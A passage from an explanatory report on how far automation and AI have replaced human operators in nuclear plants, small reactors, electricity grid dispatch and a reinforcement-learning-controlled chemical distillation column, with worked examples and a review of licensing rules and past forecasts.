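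Both sides want the first response to be automatic, so they disagree less than the air-bag comparison suggests. They differ over whether operators should be able to overrule that response later, and the answer depends on whether operators more often correct the automation's mistakes or make new ones. Three famous accidents cannot show which is more common, because cases in which an operator prevents an accident do not become famous. Lipták's four conditions do not cover how many people should be on duty, so a plant could meet them all and keep a full crew.

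### AI at operating plants

The best-documented recent tool is PRO-AID, a program that finds faulty equipment and sensors. It does the kind of diagnosis that the NRC studied after Three Mile Island. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, develops the program, which Menser (2024) traces back to the 1990s in *Staying Ahead of the Curve*.

PRO-AID uses the plant's piping diagram to build a physics-based model. The model calculates values that no instrument measures, and these serve as "virtual" sensors. The program then looks for faults that could each explain all the readings and ranks them by probability. In an invented example, a pipe carries 100 litres a second and splits into branches that carry 60 and 40. The meter on the main pipe drops to 90, but the branch meters do not change. If the pump's speed and pressure also imply a flow of 100, the main meter is probably wrong,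 and PRO-AID would stop using it.

Argonne says a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is used only to explain the diagnosis in plain language and answer operators' questions about it. The diagnosis comes from the physics model and logical rules, which makes it easier to check than one produced by a language model alone.

PRO-AID automates the analysis of the plant's condition, and people decide what to do about it. It does not move control rods or valves. Argonne has tested it with nuclear operators on a full-scale simulator and on data from two American utilities. In April 2025 it was not yet in use at any commercial nuclear plant, according to Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

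The developers expect automation to save labour. Richard Vilim, a senior nuclear engineer at Argonne, said that if a machine took over some lower-level work, "when someone retires, you don't need to replace him or her." According to Argonne, automatic monitoring could replace the rounds on which staff inspect equipment, and the remaining monitoring could move to a remote centre. Those savings would come mostly from jobs outside the licensed crew, whose minimum size the NRC sets.

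The NRC anticipated tools of this kind in its 2005 guidance, writing that "intelligent agents" and similar systems could help crews monitor a plant, assess disturbances and plan a response, and that automation might allow smaller crews. But it told its reviewers to examine how people would work with such systems and how safety would be affected if operators took a less active part. The guidance predates today's AI, so it is more useful for understanding the tests a smaller crew would face than for assessing any particular product.

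More ambitious automation was still at the research stage in September 2025, when *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* presented a facility for studying it. The paper gives an economic reason for considering more automation in the advanced reactors now close to deployment.

### Which forecasts came true

Uhrig's forecast about tasks was partly right. CANDU plants had already automated most of their control functions when he wrote, so automation was feasible, but it spread slowly, and American plants were still replacing analog equipment in 2017. He gave no year or staffing figure, so the only other part of his forecast that can be scored concerns responsibility, which in the United States remains with licensed people on duty.

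The IAEA staff were right that computers would support operators, though they made no dated prediction about control rooms. No large plant, in Japan or elsewhere, has achieved the Japanese goal of replacing the operator's role, but Miki and colleagues claimed only to have a good method for building such a system, and set no deadline. March-Leuba and colleagues predicted more automation in "the 21st century", so their forecast period runs to 2100. Vilim's remark about retirements is the only one of these forecasts that concerns staffing, and it is too recent to judge.

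## Small reactors designed to run without operators on site

The American minimum staffing rule adds little to the price of a large plant's electricity but could make a small one uneconomic. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant needs 20 licensed operators to cover its shifts and each costs $200,000 a year. Running 90% of the time, a 1,000-megawatt plant would spend about 50 cents per megawatt-hour on operators, while a 5-megawatt plant would spend about $100. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, a commentary from a research group that favours nuclear power, argues that operator requirements written for large plants can become a main cause of cost and complexity in small ones. Designers of small reactors have therefore had a strong reason to do without operators on site, and have looked for ways to do so since the 1960s.

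### Why a small reactor can wait

An hour after shutdown, a reactor's fuel still gives off heat, called decay heat, at a little over 1% of full power. In a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1% is 30 megawatts, which pumps usually have to carry away. In a 10-megawatt reactor it is 100 kilowatts, and in a 20-kilowatt research reactor it is 200 watts.

A pool of water can absorb a small reactor's decay heat for days. If a 10-megawatt reactor sat in 200 cubic metres of water (an invented size) at 68°C with no cooling, 100 kilowatts of decay heat would warm the water by one degree every 2.3 hours and bring it close to boiling in about three days.

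In a suitable design, warming also weakens the chain reaction. Engineers use the term reactivity for whatever pushes the reaction up or down. If a control rod moves too far out and adds reactivity, the core heats up until the warming has cancelled the addition:

temperature rise = reactivity added ÷ reactivity lost per degree

If the rod can add at most 4 units of reactivity and the core loses 0.1 units for each degree it warms (invented figures again), the core settles 40 degrees warmer and the power stops rising. This works only if nobody can add more reactivity than the designers allowed for, so designers limit how much the rods control and keep users away from the core.

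A small reactor can therefore have a very large safety margin of the kind the National Research Council wanted to protect in air traffic control. If nobody has to act for 72 hours and an operator can reach the site in six, the margin is 66 hours.

Snell, who worked for the CANDU's state-owned developer, Atomic Energy of Canada (AECL), warned designers in *Small Reactor Operating Mode* against starting from the number of staff they would like. Snell's method was to list every duty of an operator at a large plant and ask whether local staff, remote staff or the reactor's own physics could take over each one.

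### SLOWPOKE-2

A Canadian study in the mid-1960s found that small reactors for factories, mines and northern villages could not compete with diesel generators while oil cost about C$3 a barrel, according to *Small Canadian Reactors for Heat, Electricity, Research and Isotopes*, an AECL paper from the late 1980s. To compete, the reactors would have needed much cheaper fuel or a technical breakthrough that let them run without complex safety systems and without operators, which was "unheard of at the time".

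AECL soon had a tiny reactor that could do this. In the late 1960s, John Hilborn led the development of SLOWPOKE, a research reactor that sits at the bottom of a pool. By November 1973, AECL was presenting it to American nuclear engineers as a demonstration of "unattended operation" in the paper *SLOWPOKE* (1973). SLOWPOKE-2 produces 20 kilowatts of heat, about as much as ten kettles. Seven institutions in Canada and one in Jamaica acquired a SLOWPOKE-2, mostly to analyse samples and train students.

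A single motor-driven rod, responding to a neutron detector, controls the SLOWPOKE-2 reactor. The reactor has no automatic shutdown system because its physics makes one unnecessary. It could run without an attendant because there was so little to control. CANDU stations were far more automated but kept their crews.

The Canadian regulator licensed SLOWPOKE-2 to run unattended for up to 24 hours at a time, according to Snell and Canadian Nuclear Laboratories. Someone monitors it remotely during that time. The researchers who use the reactor could become licensed operators without formal training in reactor technology, but they had to qualify in radiation protection. They are not allowed to open the core or handle the fuel.

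The Royal Military College of Canada's *Canada & SLOWPOKE* describes SLOWPOKE-2 as the only type of reactor licensed in Canada for unattended automatic operation. The college's reactor started in 1985 and is licensed until June 2043, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Royal Military College of Canada SLOWPOKE-2 research reactor*. This licensing is good evidence that a regulator will accept an unattended reactor, but only for a day at a time and at less than a hundred-thousandth of the power of a large plant.

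### The heating reactor

AECL then tried to make the reactor 500 times more powerful to heat buildings. In *Small Reactors for Low Temperature Heating*, Hilborn and Glen proposed units of 2 to 20 megawatts that would be "unattended most of the time". One remote centre could monitor many of them, with a licensed operator always on call. AECL's 2-megawatt demonstration reactor, built at its Whiteshell laboratories in Manitoba, first sustained a chain reaction in 1987.

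The Christian Science Monitor's *Canada offers `mini-nuke' heating system* reported in February 1988 that the company aimed to install the first unit in the early 1990s. Gerry Lynch, the project manager, called nuclear heating "the wave of the future". Three Hungarian companies had signed an agreement that could lead to ten or more sales. Each unit would cost C$5 million to C$7 million and heat perhaps 1,000 apartments.

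The larger reactor needed more than the small one, including two independent shutdown systems and two groups of operators. One of the shutdown systems relied only on the temperature of materials in the fuel bundles. Local operators, who would mainly run the conventional heating plant, would visit the reactor's control room from time to time and answer a pager if something went wrong. They could shut the reactor down but not start it. Trained nuclear operators elsewhere would check a monitoring station periodically, diagnose problems, and travel to the site for refuelling and repairs. The design still required operators, but a nuclear specialist no longer had to sit beside the reactor.

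Canada's regulator, then called the Atomic Energy Control Board, raised ten issues before AECL applied for any construction licence, and AECL spent two years answering them. The hardest was what would happen if a control rod suddenly came out. AECL enlarged the core and added rods so that each one had less effect, and the board accepted the new core in principle. Almost a year later, the board also accepted the plan for local and remote operators as a basis for further development, but it put off a conclusion on containment. The board had not approved a commercial reactor, for reasons other than the staffing plan.

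Public opposition did more damage. In 1987 AECL began negotiating to give a heating reactor to a university hospital in Sherbrooke, Quebec. According to Edwards (1991), in *Nuclear Medicine, Radio-isotopes and Nuclear Reactors*, Sherbrooke turned it down, AECL met strong opposition when it offered one to the University of Saskatchewan, and the company eventually scrapped the idea. Edwards was a campaigner against nuclear power, but the Royal Military College, which is proud of its SLOWPOKE, also blames public opposition in part. Edwards mentions the lack of on-site staff when describing how experimental the reactor was, so running it without operators, which was supposed to make it cheap, may have made people less willing to accept it.

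Edwards also writes that unresolved safety questions kept the demonstration reactor from ever running at full power. The Christian Science Monitor had reported in 1988 that the reactor was "working fine". Both accounts can be true, since a reactor can run well at part power. But AECL needed a full-power demonstration to persuade customers.

The economics were doubtful too. The hospital's chairman expected the reactor, a C$7.5 million investment, to save C$200,000 to C$250,000 a year on heating. A customer who had to pay for it would have needed 30 to 38 years to recover the money from heating savings alone, although the hospital also hoped to make medical isotopes. The Post Millennial, a Canadian news site, attributes the failure to cheap natural gas. It is a weak source, but the explanation fits the hospital's figures.

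### NuScale's twelve reactors and three operators

The American company NuScale wanted to keep operators in the control room but have each one look after more reactors. Its plant could hold up to 12 small reactors, all run from one room. The NRC's staffing table covers at most three units, so NuScale had to justify its own staffing level.

NuScale first planned for six licensed operators. It later tested crews of three on a control room simulator in heavy-workload scenarios. In 2021 the NRC approved three licensed operators for all 12 modules. It also let NuScale drop the shift technical advisor, an engineering post the agency introduced after Three Mile Island.

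Going from four operators for one reactor to one operator for every four reactors is a smaller change than it sounds. The modules in the design that the NRC certified produce 50 megawatts each, so a crew of three would run twelve modules producing 600 megawatts, or 200 megawatts per operator. The minimum crew of four at a single 1,000-megawatt unit runs 250 megawatts per operator. The approval let a plant made of small reactors come close to the labour productivity of a large one, which it could not have done if every module had needed its own crew.

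No plant in service has yet used NuScale's three-person control room crew. In 2023, NuScale and a Utah-led group of utilities cancelled the plant that would have been the first. Simulator tests can show whether three people can handle the events the testers thought of, but not how well the crew would stay alert through years of quiet shifts.

### What microreactor developers promise

Microreactors are smaller still, usually producing no more than about 20 megawatts of electricity. Promises that they will run by themselves date back to at least the late 1980s, when AECL was working with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States on the Nuclear Battery, a solid graphite reactor for remote sites such as radar stations. Pipes containing a little potassium would carry heat out of the core without pumps. If all the pipes failed, the rising core temperature would reduce the power even if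 the control rods were stuck. AECL expected the reactor to run unattended for about a year at a time while people at a central location monitored it.

AECL planned a demonstration unit but gave no date for it. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in January 2025 AECL and Canadian Nuclear Laboratories were asking companies whether they were interested in the Nuclear Battery and SLOWPOKE designs. The battery was now supposed to run for about 15 years without refuelling, but it may still need somebody to watch it every day.

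Newer developers' claims should be read with the same care. Westinghouse, for instance, has promoted its eVinci microreactor since the late 2010s as able to adjust its own output to demand. This is a forecast about automating a task, and the computers at Pickering were already regulating reactor power in 1971. It does not specify how many people must be on duty.

No commercial microreactor was operating anywhere in mid-2026, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules For New Era*. That year, after a 14-month review, the NRC approved construction of the first American small modular reactor, at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Clinch River site (NRC 2026). But that reactor is much larger than a microreactor, and a construction permit does not authorize operation.

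### The American rules of 2026

Until 2026, a company that wanted to run an American power reactor with fewer operators usually had to argue for an exception, as NuScale did. The NRC is now changing the rules, partly because an executive order of May 2025 required it to revise its regulations wholesale. By late October 2026, it had finalized only one of the three changes that affect operators.

| Rule | Status in late October 2026 | Effect on operators |
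|---|---|---|
| Part 53, for new reactors | Final, in force since 29 April | A simpler form of operator licence at plants that do not rely on human action for safety |
| Part 57, for microreactors | Proposed on 1 May | Remote or autonomous operation, possibly with one operator for several reactors |
| Overhaul of the existing reactor rules | Proposed in mid-2026 | More flexible licensing of control-room staff, including at existing plants |

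Part 53 creates a category called self-reliant-mitigation facilities. The law firm Perkins Coie describes these as plants whose designs meet the safety criteria without relying on people to limit the effects of an accident. They can use "generally licensed reactor operators" instead of operators whom the NRC licenses individually. The regulation itself grants a general licence to anyone who meets its conditions. According to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), this reduces the need for site-specific operator licensing.

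This makes operators cheaper to train and easier to move between plants, but the plants still need them. Other plants under Part 53 still need individually licensed operators and senior operators, and the requirements for those licences take up much of the chapter on operation in CustomsMobile's copy of the rule. The category also follows Snell's reasoning, because a plant qualifies through its physical design. Better control software would not be enough if people still had to step in during an accident.

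An NRC summary of the microreactor proposal lists features that would allow off-site or autonomous operation, along with staffing and qualification requirements adjusted to the operator's smaller role. POWER Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet.

One operator could more plausibly oversee many reactors if faults in them develop slowly. Suppose a fault takes the operator two hours to deal with, and every reactor can safely wait 72 hours. If a bad software update upset many reactors at once, the operator could in principle deal with 36 of them in turn. If each needed action within 30 minutes, the operator would be too late even for the first. These figures are invented and leave out sleep and travel, but they show why staffing depends more on how long a reactor can safely wait than on how many screens one person can watch.

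The NRC had not settled these questions when it published the proposal. It specifically asked for comments, due by 15 June, on remote and autonomous operation, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026). In a final rule on another subject that October, the NRC still described what Part 57 would do "if finalized".

That October rule lets applicants use evidence from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has authorised and tested. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (Hale, 2026) calls it the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order. The rule could help a developer prove that a reactor cools itself without human help, but it does not change staffing requirements.

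The NRC's proposed 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*) matters most to existing plants. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reproduces the NRC's list of the main changes, which includes flexibility in licensing control-room staff but not a lower minimum number of staff on each shift. It would therefore be premature to tell an existing plant that it can soon run with fewer people.

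The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI includes a separate scale for the technology. At level 0 a plant uses no AI. At level 1 the machine offers insights that help a person decide, and at level 2 it works more closely with the person, who still decides. At level 3 the machine decides under human supervision, and at level 4 it decides with no human intervention. PRO-AID, Argonne's diagnostic program, fits at level 1. The scale helps the NRC plan its reviews but does not authorise anything. It also does not measure how well a plant can run without people. SLOWPOKE-2, for example, would be at level 0 because it uses no AI to control itself.

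### Scoring the small-reactor forecasts

The 1960s study was right that running without operators would require a much simpler reactor. SLOWPOKE-2 was such a reactor, and it appeared within about a decade. The larger version did not find a market, so removing the attendant was not enough to make nuclear heat competitive.

Lynch's target of a first heating reactor in the early 1990s was not met. *Slowpoke licensing model*, a 1989 report by Snell, Takats and Szivos, predicted that the same design could run without a licensed operator in continuous attendance and that it would stand in cities. The prediction about cities was wrong. The prediction about operators was never tested in commercial service, though the regulator had accepted the operating plan as a basis for further work. People would still have been responsible for the reactors if these forecasts had come true, since AECL always intended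 to have a licensed operator on call.

NuScale's staffing case will be settled if a full plant runs for several years with three licensed operators per shift and the NRC does not require more. A microreactor's autonomy can be judged by its operating licence, which should show how long the reactor may run with nobody on site, whether someone must watch it continuously from elsewhere, how many reactors that person may watch, and who may restart one after an automatic shutdown. A developer who promises autonomy could say today what it expects on all four points, and by what year.

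## Electricity grid dispatch

An electricity grid has only seconds to correct a mismatch between supply and demand, whereas a small reactor may be able to go days without an operator. Dispatch means keeping supply equal to demand, choosing the cheapest set of generators whose output the network can safely carry, and leaving enough slack to withstand the sudden loss of any one generator, line or other element (the N-1 requirement).

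Grid control is divided into layers that work on different time scales. *On an Information and Control Architecture for Future Electric Energy Systems* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes protection systems that act within milliseconds, controls on each generator that act within seconds, and decisions, made days ahead, about which power stations to start. Engineers have traditionally designed each layer on the assumption that the faster ones have already settled. A control room can therefore automate one layer while people still run another.

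### Automatic generation control

Adjusting generators to follow demand was the first part of grid control that computers took over. In *Power System Control Centers* (2005), Wu, Moslehi and Bose trace it to the analog computers that power companies used in the 1950s. Digital computers followed in the 1960s. The program, called automatic generation control, runs every 4 to 10 seconds. In a 2023 review of grid control, Giri called it the only closed-loop application in the energy management system, the main software of a grid control room.

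A large grid consists of control areas, each of which balances its own supply and demand and trades power with its neighbours. The whole grid shares one frequency, which falls when demand exceeds supply. A low frequency shows that somebody is generating too little, but not who. Each area therefore calculates its own area control error (ACE):

ACE = (NIa − NIs) − 10B(Fa − Fs)

- NIa is the actual net interchange, the power flowing out to neighbours minus the power flowing in, in megawatts.
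- NIs is the scheduled net interchange.
- B is the frequency bias, a negative number that expresses how strongly the area responds to a change in frequency, in megawatts per 0.1 hertz. The 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz.
- Fa and Fs are the actual and scheduled frequencies, in hertz.

Suppose an area is scheduled to export 500 megawatts but is exporting 520. Its B is −50, and the frequency is 0.02 hertz low. The first term of the formula is 20 megawatts and the second is −10, so the error is 10 megawatts and the computer lowers generation by that amount.

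The area generates less even though the whole grid is short, because it is giving its neighbours 20 megawatts of help when it should be giving 10 at this frequency. If it has a single neighbour with the same B, that neighbour is importing 20 megawatts more than scheduled and its error is −30 megawatts, so its computer raises generation by 30. Together the two areas add the 20 megawatts they need to restore the frequency, and neither computer needs information about what the other is doing.

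NERC, which writes reliability rules for the North American grid, uses this formula with an added term that corrects for meter errors. NERC limits the 12-month average of each area's error multiplied by the error in frequency, but doesn't require the area's error to be zero at every moment. An area does worst under this rule when it pushes the frequency further from its target.

Nobody approves the individual corrections. The task is unusually well suited to closed-loop control because the goal is a single number, each step is small, and a new measurement arrives within seconds, so a mistake can be corrected quickly.

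### Choosing generators and preparing for failures

The other main programs rely on data about the grid's current state. The raw measurements arrive every few seconds, at slightly different times and with unknown errors, so a program called a state estimator compares them with a mathematical model of the network and calculates the most plausible flows and voltages.

In a hypothetical example, a meter shows 100 megawatts entering a substation, while meters on its two outgoing lines show 60 and 43. The power entering must equal the power leaving, so at least one reading is wrong. If the three meters are equally reliable, the smallest overall correction is one megawatt each, which gives 101 in and 59 and 42 out. A real estimator does this for thousands of measurements at once, typically every 10 to 30 seconds, according to Giri.

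Contingency analysis uses this picture of the grid to calculate whether each possible failure on a list would overload the remaining lines or push the voltage outside its limits. It is decision support, because it ranks the dangerous cases and the operators decide whether to act on them.

Transmission limits also determine which generators run. Suppose a city needs 800 megawatts. A distant power station can supply it for $20 per megawatt-hour over two lines that can carry 500 megawatts each, while a station in the city charges $50. Buying everything from the distant station would cost $16,000 an hour, but if one line failed, the other would have to carry all 800 megawatts. The N-1 rule requires the grid to withstand the loss of any single component, so the distant station can send only 500 megawatts. The city station supplies the other 300, and the total cost rises to $25,000 an hour.

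In many electricity markets, software solves a much larger version of this problem about every five minutes, using the prices generators bid. Wu and colleagues explain that automatic generation control then takes its setpoints from the market's results. Computers thus make most of the routine choices about how much power each generator produces.

### The work left to operators

*State of the automation & Closed loop contingency alleviation* (Kirschen, 2017) reviews the operator's work task by task. The table summarises the result.

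| Operator's job | What computers did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the coming days and weeks | Ran increasingly sophisticated simulations | Gathered data and dealt with unusual events such as severe weather and eclipses |
| Normal running | Balanced supply and demand and ran the five-minute markets | Gave safety clearances for maintenance, handled nuisance alarms and dealt with neighbouring grids |
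| Recovering from a foreseeable failure | Triggered some very fast responses, often by cutting off customers | Changed generator output and switched lines and voltage equipment |
| Handling emergencies beyond what planners thought credible | Advised on splitting the network, in a French scheme since dropped | Made the decisions |
| Restoring supply after a blackout | Had no general procedure to follow, since no two blackouts are alike | Coordinated field crews, power stations and specialists |

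Kirschen thought computers could probably take over more of grid dispatch, including the steps that bring a grid back to N-1 after a failure. Cases where someone must act immediately to keep the grid stable were harder. Operators prefer to avoid these cases by running the grid cautiously, which costs $9,000 an hour in the example of the city.

The alternative is to run closer to the limit and rely on a fast automatic response. In the example, the distant station could send all 800 megawatts if a device reliably cut 300 megawatts of demand the instant a line failed. Such devices are called remedial action schemes. Most respond to a particular event, such as the loss of a certain line, because it is hard to define every grid condition in which they should act. Engineers therefore keep adding new schemes, and Kirschen warned that nobody understood their interactions well.

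In a more ambitious French scheme, the electricity company EDF developed a way to split the network in an emergency, to save some parts while others collapsed. EDF ran it as decision support and discontinued it after several false alarms. Testing it this way was sensible, because each false alarm could have broken up a healthy grid if the scheme had acted automatically.

Kirschen and two colleagues proposed a controller that would respond to a failure by making a small change to generation or voltage, measuring how the grid responded, and repeating. This would avoid calculating a complete new plan, which takes time and relies on an inaccurate model. The controller relieved overloads and voltage problems on a standard test network with 118 connection points, but only in simulation.

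Switching lines on and off, which reroutes the power, is harder to automate in small steps. Twenty switches can be set in more than a million combinations, and one operation can shift a large flow at once. Marot, Kelly and colleagues found in *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (2022) that operators in most control rooms still did the switching by hand and stepped in for unplanned outages and emergencies.

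### From the 1965 blackout to the 2003 blackout

The best-known early call for computers in grid control followed the 1965 blackout in the northeastern United States. The commission investigating it urged utilities to "expand the effective use of computers in power system planning and operation". It wanted control rooms to have a quick way to check whether the grid was within safe limits. The commission was recommending computers for analysis, and it gave no year and did not forecast that they would replace operators.

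Engineers developed programs for contingency analysis in the 1970s. Three decades later, many control areas still didn't run the analysis in real time, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official account of the 2003 blackout. FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, was one of them.

On 14 August 2003, a FirstEnergy generating unit near Cleveland shut down at 1:31 p.m. The grid could still withstand any one of more than 800 possible failures. At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled, and nothing warned the operators. The computer hosting it failed, and then the backup failed after taking over the stalled program. Technicians restarted the main computer at 3:08 p.m. and believed they had fixed the problem, but they didn't check with the operators, and the alarms stayed frozen. Screens that normally refreshed within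 three seconds sometimes took almost a minute.

Meanwhile, three major lines disconnected after touching trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. After the first line failed, at 3:05 p.m., the grid no longer met the N-1 standard. Operators had 30 minutes under the rules to correct this, but the second line failed after 27 minutes. FirstEnergy's operators did not know that they had lost either line.

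The operators had plenty of hints that something was wrong. A neighbouring utility called at 2:32 p.m. about a line that had briefly disconnected, and again at 3:19 p.m. to confirm it. The operator replied that there was no problem because there had been no alarms. Staff at a nuclear plant reported voltage spikes. The operators rarely shared such clues with each other, and one of them worked across the hall from the rest. It was 3:42 p.m. before an operator told the technicians that the computers were not updating.

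A second control room might have caught the problem. MISO, which oversaw reliability in the region, had a state estimator that normally ran every five minutes. At midday it had given a bad result because its data did not show that a line was out of service. An analyst corrected this but went to lunch without turning the automatic runs back on. When colleagues noticed, the status of another line was wrong in the data. The estimator and the contingency analysis were not fully working again until 4:04 p.m.

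Two minutes later, a fourth major line disconnected, and the blackout spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario. The line's protective relay measured high current and low voltage and reacted as though there were a short circuit, although the line had not touched a tree. The relay worked as designed, but disconnecting the line pushed its load onto others, which then disconnected too.

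Investigators calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. That was more than a fifth of the area's demand, and cutting it would have been a drastic step for operators whose screens showed no emergency. FirstEnergy also lacked an adequate automatic system for cutting demand when the voltage fell. The case therefore supports more automation in one respect, because the utility's measurements remained mostly accurate and a simple local device could have acted on them. A more elaborate system that depended on MISO's estimator would have missed the emergency, as the operators did.

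### Operator certification

All the FirstEnergy and MISO operators involved already held NERC certificates. Certification covered the basics of the job but little about emergencies, and FirstEnergy had never trained its operators on a simulator. NERC also had no power to enforce its rules.

NERC's standard on operators' credentials took effect in April 2005. In 2007 federal regulators approved it and dozens of other NERC standards, which became mandatory. The regulators later required emergency training for every system operator. Misleading equipment had contributed to the failure, as it had at Three Mile Island, and in both cases part of the response was to demand better-prepared people.

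NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* standard, as adopted in 2018, requires a certified operator in every position that controls the main grid in real time. An uncertified person may do the work only if directly supervised by a certified operator at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for it. Unlike the nuclear staffing rule, the standard sets no minimum number of people per shift. A company that automated some of the work could therefore have fewer positions, but it would still have to staff the remaining ones.

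### The self-healing grid

The blackouts of 2003 also encouraged a bolder forecast. Moslehi and Kumar (2006), in *Vision for a self-healing power grid*, described a grid that would recognise developing problems, contain them and restore service. They based the article on research for an industry consortium and published it in the magazine of ABB, which sold grid control systems.

The design would place programs called intelligent agents, working in repeating cycles, in substations, control areas and regions. An hourly cycle would check that there was enough generation, and a five-minute cycle would look 10 to 20 minutes ahead and update the limits for the faster cycles. The fastest cycle, at 10 milliseconds, would cut off customers, disconnect generators or split the grid if necessary. No operator could approve an action at that speed, so this cycle had to be closed-loop. People would still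 watch the grid and receive alerts from the slower cycles.

Moslehi and Kumar wrote that all the technologies were "either in use or proven in concept". But they admitted it could be a major challenge to decide how much freedom the agents should have at each level and how to resolve conflicts between them. Kirschen saw the same problem in remedial action schemes a decade later.

Part of the vision exists in the form of remedial action schemes. According to Giri, these have been in service for decades and have helped to stop cascading blackouts, though the number of blackouts prevented is hard to estimate. But the schemes were in use before 2006, and Moslehi and Kumar described some of them as forerunners of their agents, so the forecast deserves only limited credit for them.

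Local networks offer better support for the forecasts. Giri describes software that locates a fault, isolates it and reroutes the supply around it. Suppose a line serves 3,000 homes in three equal sections and a branch falls on the middle one. The software opens switches on either side of the damage, restores the first section's usual supply and feeds the third from a neighbouring line. Only the 1,000 homes in the middle section wait for the repair crew. Many substations that feed such networks already run unattended.

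A system that uses sub-second measurements to protect the whole grid is not yet in use. In 2023 Giri still described such a scheme as an exciting prospect. In the Iberian blackout of 2025, the automatic defences failed and people had to restore the supply.

The forecast was partly right about the task, but it set no year and predicted no reduction in staff. Responsibility did not move to the software, at least in North America, where NERC's rule places it with a certified operator. The 1965 commission was right that computers could check the grid's limits quickly, but having the programs did not ensure that control rooms used them.

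### AI assistants and automated dispatch

In 2020 Marot, Rozier and colleagues at RTE, the French grid operator, published a design for an AI assistant in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*. They explain that operators usually search for solutions by hand and test them in a simulator, using experience to decide what to try. The assistant would rank the problems, show only the relevant information and recommend actions. A person would approve each decision and remain responsible for it.

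The researchers considered a fully autonomous grid and rejected it, arguing that only people could reasonably provide the coordination, accountability and explanations that such a critical system needs. They also worried that operators who followed persuasive recommendations would gradually lose their expertise. These are arguments about how a grid ought to work, and the paper presents no trial of how often the assistant would be right.

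Two years later, Marot and colleagues from the Dutch grid operator TenneT and elsewhere described software with more autonomy. They compared future operators to airline pilots, who plan a route and let the autopilot follow it. In their sketch of the period from 2030, automated tools handle most real-time work, while people plan ahead and take over when the automation fails. They suggested that operators might not need to confirm actions where a fast response is essential and where a process consistently produces the expected result.

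The grid tasks where speed matters most seldom produce enough operating data to judge a program's reliability. A program that dispatches generators every five minutes makes more than 100,000 decisions a year, so engineers can soon see how reliable it is. Speed matters more for a program that splits the grid to stop a collapse, but it might have to act only once in a decade, so most of the evidence about its reliability would have to come from simulations.

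POWER Magazine's *AI-Powered Grid Management* (2026), a press release promoting a trade fair, credits AI already in use in Europe with reducing the amount of renewable electricity that goes unused because the grid cannot take it. Even if this is true, the reduction could come from better forecasts, with people or conventional software still making the dispatch decisions.

American projects are mostly about planning and advice. Larson (2026) reported in July, in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, that the Department of Energy is funding AI tools to help manage the grid and provide real-time decision support to operators. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for planning the connection of new projects to the grid, a slower job that doesn't involve controlling the live grid, according to Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*.

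Utilities also use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. If a forecast goes straight into the software that chooses the generators, it can influence dispatch without anyone approving it. In an audit, New York warned of utilities' "growing dependency" on AI, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that uneven results and poor records are holding back wider use of AI. One expert said few utilities could later trace what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. After the 2003 blackout, investigators could work out from telephone transcripts and computer logs what each operator had known, almost minute by minute. A utility that let AI switch lines without approval would need records at least as good, because a certified operator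 would still have to answer for the result.

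## Chemical plants controlled by machine learning since 2020

In January 2022, a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, first let an AI program move valves without anyone's approval. The program controls part of a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances mixed with it, so separating them takes careful control of the column's heat and liquid level. Some of the heat is waste heat, and the rest comes from steam, which costs money.

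The process was already automatic except for two valves, which operators adjusted about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The article appeared in the trade magazine Control Global and was sponsored by Yokogawa, the control-system maker that supplied the program. The operators had to keep the level steady, use as much waste heat as possible, and react when rain or snow suddenly cooled the air.

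### What conventional control could not do

A feedback controller, like the one on the water tank, usually reads one measurement and adjusts one valve, so it works poorly when several disturbances occur at once. In model-based control, which the industry calls advanced process control, a computer chooses the setpoints for these controllers, as at Port Arthur. It predicts what will happen next from equations that describe how the plant responds, and recalculates as new readings arrive.

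Yokogawa (2022) lists conditions that model-based control handles badly, including liquids that vaporise rapidly, big changes in the raw material and changes to the machinery. Yokogawa had a new product to promote, but the plant's own staff say in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that they had tried and failed to automate the valves with conventional methods.

### How the program learned

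The new program learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. It reads the state of the column, chooses valve positions, and receives a score, called the reward, based on what happens next. Over many attempts it finds the choices that lead to the highest total reward. Early attempts can be very bad, so engineers trained the program in a simulator they built of the plant. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology had designed the algorithm to learn from few attempts. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) reports that in simulations the algorithm achieved stable control within about 30 rounds of learning.

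Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute, calls the design of the reward the key to the method. An invented reward shows why:

reward = −(level error)² − 2 × steam

The level error is in percentage points and the steam in tonnes an hour. Suppose the program can hold the steam at 5 tonnes, which keeps the level 1 point off target, or cut it to 3 tonnes, which lets the error grow from 1 point to 2 and then 4 over three steps. Cutting scores better at the first step (−7 against −11), but over the three steps it totals −39, against −33 for holding, so the program learns to hold. If the engineers raise the weight on steam from 2 to 4, the totals become −57 for cutting and −63 for holding, and the program learns to cut. People still decide how much steam a steady level is worth, as they did when they wrote the profit equation for the RW-300.

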